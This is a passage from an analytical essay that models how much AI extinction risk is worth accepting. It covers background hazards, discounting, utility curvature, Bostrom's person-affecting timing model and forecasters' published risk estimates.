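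Each of these would lower λ, and together they could make it negative. The AI risk would then grow during the delay, and Binder's planner would do better to launch at once, however small the background hazard. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the probability of disaster is not fixed, because it depends on the choices of developers and governments. λ depends on those choices too, so an estimate of it has to specify who pauses, who keeps going and what the pausing companies do instead.

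## When only people now living count

The planner in the earlier calculations counts everyone who might ever live. Without discounting, this often makes the tolerable AI risk tiny, because extinction could cut humanity's future short by hundreds of thousands of years. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist count, so extinction is bad only because it kills the 8 billion or so people alive at the time, all of whom would eventually die anyway.

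Humanity might last another 870,000 years without AI, but people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If their chance of dying were the same every year, it would be 2.5%. An extinction risk from other causes of one in six per century adds only 0.18 percentage points a year, about a fourteenth as much.

In the cutoff formula, this death rate works like a discount rate of 2.5%. With γ = 2 and no background hazard, infinite wealth without longer lives would justify an AI risk of 7.9%, close to the 7.1% for Jones's planner. An AI that only removed a background hazard of one in six per century would justify a risk of 6.8%. Only much longer lives can justify a far higher risk, as they did when Jones assumed that AI would halve mortality.

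### A life expectancy of 1,400 years

Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaving the impersonal view for later work. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Failure kills everyone immediately. Success cuts everyone's mortality to that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, and keeps it there. Life expectancy is then 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. A launch at risk δ raises life expectancy if

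(1 − δ) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would be 33%.

Bostrom's model has no separate background hazard, but it is easy to add one. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate from ordinary causes before AI and m₁ the rate afterwards. If AI leaves the hazard h unchanged, the cutoff is

δ* = 1 − (m₁ + h) / (m₀ + h) = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + h)

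| Background hazard per century | Life expectancy after AI, hazard unchanged | Cutoff, hazard unchanged | Cutoff, hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,400 years | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| 0.8% | 1,260 years | 96.8% | 97.2% |
| 4% | 900 years | 95.6% | 97.2% |
| 7% | 680 years | 94.3% | 97.2% |
| 17% | 390 years | 90.5% | 97.3% |

If AI leaves the extinction hazard from other causes unchanged, a higher hazard lowers the tolerable AI risk for people now living, whereas it usually raised it for an impersonal planner with γ above 1. The results differ because the benefits arrive at different times. A hazard of one in six per century takes less than three years off a life expectancy of 40 years, but about 1,000 years off one of 1,400. It therefore removes most of what people now living could gain from AI, but very little of what they could lose.

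Even so, the cutoff stays above 90% at every hazard in the table. At the highest of these hazards, an impersonal planner with γ = 2 and no discounting accepts an AI extinction risk of at most 1.2% if AI leaves the hazard unchanged. Discounting narrows this gap because most of the extra years are far away. At the 3% discount rate Bostrom uses in many of his examples, the person-affecting cutoff is 44%, and a hazard of one in six lowers it to 43%.

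### Choosing a launch date

Bostrom's other models allow people to wait while AI becomes safer. Suppose that safety research lowers the AI risk δ at a yearly rate λ. Another year of waiting improves the chance of a successful launch by λδ. People also live an ordinary year in the meantime, which is worth 1/1,400 of the life that success would bring, or m₁. Against this, a share m₀ of people die during the year, which costs them a long life if the launch would have succeeded. The gains and the loss balance when

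λδ + m₁ = m₀(1 − δ), which gives δ* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ)

With λ at 10%, people should launch once the AI risk falls to 19.4%. Adding a background hazard of one in six raises this threshold to 20.6% if AI removes the hazard and lowers it to 19.2% if it doesn't.

In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), a planner who cares only about humanity's survival has a threshold of 1.8% at the same hazard. If launching today carried a 50% risk, that planner would wait 33 years, while people who cared only about their own lifespans would wait about nine.

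The best wait is longer when the AI risk is very high and falls slowly. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, Bostrom finds a best wait of 14.3 years. His table gives the same figure for an initial risk of 95%, but a commenter noticed that it should be 31.4 years, which matches the formula.

A bigger problem is that the model assumes a constant death rate, which overstates how many people would die during a short delay. The model's rate is 2.5% a year, but most people with 40 years left will die near the end of that time. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. Using 0.76% for m₀ lowers the threshold for a launch today from 19% to about 6%, although the threshold would rise as the people now alive grew older. The background hazard also matters more at this lower death rate. If AI would remove a hazard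 of one in six, the threshold is about 8%.

The best launch date also depends on a person's age. Someone who expects to live only five more years should accept a launch risk of about 66%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has mortality as low as the model assumes after AI, and so loses almost nothing from a year's delay. Leaving aside any improvement in the quality of life, the 20-year-old's threshold is zero if AI leaves the background hazard unchanged and 1.8% if it removes a hazard of one in six. These are the same thresholds as for the planner who cares only about humanity's survival.

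Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He adds that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour a shorter wait.

### If mortality changes before the launch

Bostrom also tests what happens if ordinary mortality changes once a superintelligent system exists but before anyone deploys it. Mortality might rise if near-superintelligent AI helped people make bioweapons or provoke a major war, or it might fall if the AI led to treatments for ageing. He thinks a sudden rise is more likely than a sudden fall, because new medicines need long trials before they reach most of the world.

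In these tests, the AI risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months, by 25% a year for the next year, by 5% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that. Life after AI is twice as good as life now, and each additional year of life is worth slightly less than the one before. The discount rate is 3% except in the fourth column. These are the best pauses when the system already exists at the start:

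| AI risk at the start | Death rate stays at 1/40 a year | Falls to 1/1,400 | Falls to 1/1,400, discount rate 1.5% | Rises to 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 2.9 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 6.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years | 2.6 years |

Raising the yearly death rate to 1/20 adds 2.5 percentage points, about 14 times as much as a background hazard of one in six per century would add. Yet this increase shortens the best pause by less than a year in three of the four rows. A realistic background hazard would therefore make little difference to Bostrom's advice as long as ordinary mortality stays near its present level.

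That would change if medicine cured ageing without superintelligence. At a death rate of 1/1,400, a hazard of one in six would be more than twice as likely to kill a person in a given year as everything else combined, so people who expected to live for centuries would have reason to worry about human extinction for their own sake. The now-or-never cutoff would be 72% if AI removed the hazard and zero if it didn't change the hazard, ignoring any improvement in quality of life.

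### Whether AI would deliver the extra years

The 97% cutoff depends on the life extension happening. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) gives a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years and notes that the estimate is theoretical. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence could also reduce deaths from accidents and other causes unrelated to ageing. He told a commenter that he chose the figure somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of AI risk.

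Some readers of Bostrom's paper doubted that everyone would get the treatments. If only one person in ten got them, average life expectancy after AI would be 176 years and the cutoff would be 77%. If one in a hundred got them, the cutoff would be 25%. The same figures apply if everyone would get the treatments but they have only a one in ten or one in a hundred chance of working. A high average can also come from an unfair gamble, in which everyone takes the risk and a few people get nearly all the benefit.

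Another commenter complained that Bostrom models safety progress in detail but never estimates the chance of curing ageing without superintelligence. If people now alive had a 10% chance of living 1,400 years without superintelligence, the now-or-never cutoff would fall to 87%, and a 50% chance would lower it to 49%. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing people for later revival, would justify a slower approach to AI. But he noted that longevity research has advanced slowly and that very few people choose to be frozen.

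The model also treats death as the worst outcome. The commenter cousin_it argued that powerful people might align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure were as bad for each person as 1,400 years of good life are good, the cutoff would fall from 97% to 49%. But Bostrom points out that misaligned AI might not kill everyone, in which case the tolerable chance of misalignment would be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

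### How much people want to live for centuries

In the simplest model, 1,400 years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40 years. Bostrom doubts that most people value life this way, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Based on studies of how patients and others value extra years, he treats the value of a lifespan as proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. This lowers the now-or-never cutoff only to 93%. With a background hazard of one in six that AI leaves unchanged, the cutoff is 83%. But the studies concern lives of ordinary length, so applying them to 1,400 years is a very large extrapolation.

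A more extreme view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, is that living much beyond 70 adds almost nothing. He concedes that it would justify much longer waits but suspects that it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but not evidence of how much anyone would value a ninth century of life.

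The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the calculation misrepresents what people want. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he predicts that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000.

He may well be right, but self-interest alone can hardly explain such a refusal. By the general cutoff formula, someone who rejects a 1% risk out of self-interest alone must think that success would make their future less than about 1% better. Few people are likely to value a healthy life of 1,000 years so little. Those who refuse more likely doubt that AI would deliver such a life, or care about something besides their own lifespan.

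### Caring about future generations

Existing people can care about those who come after them, which a calculation based on their own lifespans leaves out. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made this objection in the comments on Bostrom's paper, writing that people want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end. Bostrom replied that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct on its own, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. His paper does discuss concern for family, but only for relatives who are already alive. Caring about grandchildren favours a later launch and caring about elderly parents favours an earlier one, so he expects the two to roughly cancel out.

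Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. By that reasoning, people with 40 years left to live would take any gamble that offered more than a 3% chance of living to 1,400. Another commenter objected to the 97% cutoff on different grounds. Bostrom replied that the cutoff is only the level of risk below which life expectancy rises, and that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable.

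Commenters also disagreed about how much most people care about the distant future. As evidence that they do care, Habryka pointed to climate policy and rules requiring nuclear waste to be stored safely for centuries. Bostrom thought governments spend far more on current citizens and may even leave future generations worse off through debt. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends judging AI mainly by its benefits to the billions of people now alive. He observes that effects over billions of years almost never come up in debates about other topics.

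People do not need to care much about future generations to want a longer wait. One commenter recalculated Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for everyone who might come later. If the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait for purely selfish people is eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to give up 10% of that would wait 11 years and have a life expectancy of about 1,008 years. The AI risk is about 19% after the shorter wait and 6% after the longer one.

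For people now alive, though, a pause that lasts long enough is the same as never launching. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause would probably end the surge of investment behind AI and that restarting it would be difficult. Much like Bostrom, wolajacy sums up the danger as "if no one builds it, everyone dies". Anyone who thinks a pause is likely to last that long has a reason to use the now-or-never cutoff of 97%, but that cutoff would not apply to a pause of a few years with a firm end date.

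Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Consent matters in surgery too, since a patient can refuse an operation even when it would raise their life expectancy.

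## The hazard levels at which the verdict changes

Someone who already has an estimate of the AI risk can also run the calculation in reverse, to find how dangerous the world would have to be without AI for adopting it to be worthwhile. That level of danger is the critical hazard. A dispute about the background hazard can change the decision only if the critical hazard lies between the competing estimates.

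### Estimates of the risk from AI

| Who | Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Metaculus users | March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16% |
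| Toby Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Death of all humans within ten years | Above 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Reported September 2026 | Extinction | 10–20% |
| Elon Musk | Reported September 2026 | Extinction | Up to 20% |

The surveyed researchers disagreed widely. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of the survey's 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the survey's question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%, with much less spread. The models' answers add little evidence, because they probably repeat what people have written, including earlier polls.

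Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) quotes his estimate of "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, he considers the risk from current models low but fears a superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. The figures for Musk and for Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). *The Economics of p(doom)*, the source of the Metaculus figure, gives a different figure for Hinton, about 50%. It also lists the computer scientist Yann LeCun at below 0.01% and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky at above 95%.

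The cutoff applies to the chance of extinction if society adopts powerful AI, but most of these forecasts also cover futures in which nobody builds it. Hadshar reports a follow-up survey that asked tournament participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (cheap AI that can fully replace human labour) arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%.

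The correction can be large even for people who are already worried. *The Economics of p(doom)* splits the risk into four chances: that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that it goes wrong later if they start out right. If each chance is one half, the overall risk is 19%. If arrival is certain, the risk rises to 37.5%. A third of that comes from AI that starts with the right goals and goes wrong later, which should be counted in the hazard after adoption, not in the one-time risk.

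However, several of the figures overstate the risk of extinction because they include outcomes that people would survive. In the newest expert panel, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for a catastrophe of this size. At the same ratio, the panel's 10% would mean an extinction risk of about 2.5%.

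Some people doubt that AI will become powerful enough to transform living standards or cause extinction. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman argues that present systems improve only in parts and under human direction, and calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible (Klainerman 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). But such doubt lowers the expected benefit of AI along with the risk because, as Jones points out, an AI able to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to be dangerous.

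Four test values cover most of the range of estimates: 1% (superforecasters' estimate if general AI arrives), 5% (the median researcher's), 10% (Ord's, and the lower end of Hinton's) and 20% (the upper end of Hinton's and Musk's).

### Solving for the critical hazard

The simplest case is an AI that brings infinite consumption and removes the background hazard for good. The consumption gain, C, already justifies some AI risk. Safety has to justify the rest. Rearranging the cutoff formula for an AI risk of δ gives

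critical h = r × (δ − C) / (1 − δ)

With γ = 2 and r = 2%, C is about 7.25% near the solution. A 10% AI risk therefore needs a hazard of 2% × 2.75% / 90%, or 0.061% a year, which is 5.9% per century. (C itself depends slightly on h, so the two have to be solved together.)

If AI leaves the hazard unchanged, only consumption can justify the risk, and the formula becomes

critical h = δ(γ − 1)g₀ / (k − δ) − r

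Here g₀ is growth without AI, and k is the gap between today's utility and the ceiling, as a share of the ceiling. For γ = 2, k is 1/7 (14.3%), and for γ = 3 it is 1/13 (7.7%). When δ is at least as large as k, no hazard is high enough to change the verdict, however few years humanity has left.

The table gives the lowest hazard per century at which each AI risk becomes acceptable. "Any" means the planner accepts the risk even with no background hazard.

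| Discount rate (r) | Curvature (γ) | Effect of AI on the hazard | 1% AI risk | 5% AI risk | 10% AI risk | 20% AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | Removed | Any | Any | 5.9% | 27% |
| 2% | 2 | Unchanged | Any | Any | 93% | Never |
| 2% | 3 | Removed | Any | 4.9% | 15% | 35% |
| 2% | 3 | Unchanged | Any | Over 99% | Never | Never |
| 0.1% | 2 | Removed | 0.03% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
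| 0.1% | 2 | Unchanged | 4.9% | 62% | 99% | Never |
| 0.1% | 3 | Removed | 0.08% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 3 | Unchanged | 39% | Over 99% | Never | Never |
| 0 | 2 or 3 | Removed | Any above zero | Any above zero | Any above zero | Any above zero |
| 0 | 2 | Unchanged | 14% | 66% | 99% | Never |
| 0 | 3 | Unchanged | 45% | Over 99% | Never | Never |

### Thresholds that fall among the estimates

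A planner with γ = 2 and r = 2% accepts a 10% AI risk only if the extinction risk from other causes is above 5.9% per century. The estimates from superforecasters (0.8%) and the tournament's domain experts (4%) are below that level, but the 7% that remains when we take AI out of Ord's total is just above it. Ord also puts the AI risk at 10%, so a planner who accepts both of his numbers, and expects AI to remove the other dangers, adopts AI. The highest AI risk that planner would accept is 10.6%.

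That margin is too thin to rely on. Ord's figure covers every existential catastrophe, and the planner would refuse if extinction made up less than about four-fifths of the non-AI part. The planner would also refuse if AI only halved the hazard, which would raise the critical level to 11%, or if γ were 3, which would raise it to 15%. Ord's figure could be off by a factor of three, which is far more than enough to change the answer.

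More recent forecasts suggest a hazard below the 5.9% threshold. Metaculus users put the chance of extinction or near-extinction from all causes by 2100 at 5%, of which 3 points come from AI. The rest amounts to a non-AI hazard of about 2.8% per century. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert expects a 15% chance that a catastrophe from any cause kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 10% for one caused by AI. The difference is roughly 7% per century, but most such catastrophes would leave survivors, so the panel's figure for non-AI extinction alone should be well under 5.9%.

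Even so, the panel's reasoning shows why nobody can measure this remainder precisely. Some members argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as large risks in their own right.

The critical hazards are much lower for a patient planner if AI removes the danger. At r = 0.1% and γ = 2, a 10% AI risk becomes acceptable once the hazard reaches about 1% per century, only slightly above the superforecasters' estimate. A 1% AI risk becomes acceptable at 0.03% per century, so among the hazard levels considered here, this planner would refuse it only at the lowest fossil-record ceiling.

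These low thresholds depend on the danger lasting indefinitely without AI. If the danger would pass after a century anyway, the threshold for a 10% AI risk at r = 0.1% rises from 1% to almost 10% per century, which is above Ord's figure. At r = 2%, it rises only from 5.9% to 6.8%.

The hazard can also change the verdict for patient planners when AI does nothing to reduce it, but only if the AI risk is small. With γ = 2 and r = 0.1%, a 1% AI risk becomes acceptable when the hazard reaches 4.9% per century, which is between the domain experts' estimate and Ord's. If r is zero instead, the threshold is 14% per century, between Ord's estimate and one in six.

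### Using each group's own numbers

People who worry about AI tend to worry about other dangers too, so each group's estimate of the AI risk should be paired with its own estimate of the hazard from other causes. The superforecasters put the risk at 1% from AI and 0.8% per century from other causes, the experts at 6% and 4%, and Ord at 10% and 7%. Where Hadshar reports it, the AI figure is the risk if general AI is developed.

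With γ = 2, r = 2% and an AI that removes the hazard, all three adopt it, with cutoffs of 7.5%, 9.0% and 10.6%. With γ = 3, the cutoffs fall to 3.0%, 4.5% and 6.1%, and only the superforecasters still adopt. The experts would also adopt if they used their original 3%, so assuming that general AI arrives is enough to reverse their decision.

If AI leaves the hazard unchanged and the planner does not discount, all three refuse at either curvature. A tenfold disagreement about AI risk therefore matters less here than the choice of discount rate and curvature, on which forecasters have no special expertise.

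### Verdicts that stay the same

At a discount rate of 2%, if AI leaves the hazard from other causes unchanged, the planner's decision on each of the four test values of AI risk is the same at every hazard from the lowest fossil ceiling to one in six per century. With γ = 2, the planner accepts an AI risk of 1% or 5% and refuses 10% or 20%. With γ = 3, the planner accepts only 1%. Someone who discounts at this rate and expects AI not to change the risk from nuclear weapons or pandemics can therefore ignore the dispute between Ord and the superforecasters.

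With γ = 2 and this discount rate, the planner rejects a 20% AI risk even if AI removes the hazard completely. The hazard would have to be at least 27% per century for the planner to accept, which is higher than every non-AI estimate considered here. With γ = 1.01, which is close to log utility, the singularity cutoff is about 93%, so the planner accepts all four test values regardless of the hazard.

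If AI makes other dangers worse, a high hazard is a reason to reject it, so the critical hazard becomes a maximum. Suppose AI doubles the hazard, with γ = 2 and r = 2%. The planner then accepts a 5% AI risk only if the hazard without AI is below 4.8% per century, and a 1% risk only if that hazard is below 14%. If it is above 16%, the planner refuses even an AI with no immediate risk.

At a hazard of one in six per century, the highest multiplier at which any AI risk is acceptable is therefore just under 2, or 1.3 if γ is 3. For a planner with γ = 2 who discounts at 0.1%, it is only 1.03, so a 3% increase in the danger from other causes would cancel the value of infinite wealth.

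### Which inputs matter most

The baseline for comparing the inputs is a case with γ = 2, a singularity, Ord's non-AI hazard, and an AI that changes neither the hazard nor the death rate. The cutoff in this case is 7.3% at a 2% discount rate and 1.1% at a 0.1% rate. Each row of the next table changes one input from this baseline, except the row where AI also removes the hazard. The rows are in order of the size of their effect at the 2% rate.

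| Input and range | Cutoff at r = 2% | Cutoff at r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature, from 3 to 1.01 | 2.6% to 93% | 0.3% to 85% |
| Death rate after AI, from unchanged to halved | 7.3% to 30% | No finite answer if halved |
| Background hazard from 0.01% to 17% per century, if AI removes it | 7.1% to 15% | 0.8% to 65% |
| Hazard multiplier, from 2 to 0 | 3.9% to 10.6% | Below zero to 44% |
| Option to wait, from AI risk falling 10% a year to no option | 2.5% to 7.3% | 0.2% to 1.1% |
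| Growth with AI, from 10% to infinite consumption | 4.9% to 7.3% | 0.9% to 1.1% |
| Background hazard from 0.01% to 17% per century, if AI leaves it unchanged | 7.1% to 7.5% | 0.7% to 1.8% |

The hazard appears both near the top and at the bottom because its importance depends on how AI affects it. Better estimates of nuclear or pandemic risk would barely help a planner who expects AI to leave those risks unchanged, but they would help a great deal if there were good evidence that AI could remove those risks, especially if the planner uses a low discount rate.

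The discount rate moves the cutoff about as much as the multiplier does, but whether a lower rate raises or lowers the cutoff depends on the multiplier. Lowering r from 2% to 0.1% reduces the cutoff from 7.3% to 1.1% if AI leaves the hazard unchanged, and raises it from 10.6% to 44% if AI removes the hazard. Two people who agree that the future matters greatly can therefore disagree about whether a 10% AI risk is tolerable if only one of them expects AI to end the other dangers.

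The effect of a lower death rate is less certain than its place in the table suggests, because it depends on the faster population growth in Jones's model. At r = 0.1%, that growth outweighs discounting and the background hazard combined, so the value of the future becomes infinite. Counting only people now alive has an even larger effect, raising the cutoff to 94% at Ord's hazard, but only if AI extends life expectancy to 1,400 years.

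Curvature has by far the largest effect, mostly when γ is near 1. Raising γ from 2 to 3 lowers the cutoff at r = 2% only from 7.3% to 2.6%, a smaller change than the multiplier makes. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that most of the empirical estimates of γ it cites are above 1, which favours the cautious results. But those estimates describe ordinary individuals, and the paper predicts that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will make the actual decision. If those leaders' preferences are close to log utility, they would accept a 20% chance of extinction in return for a singularity even in a world with no other dangers.
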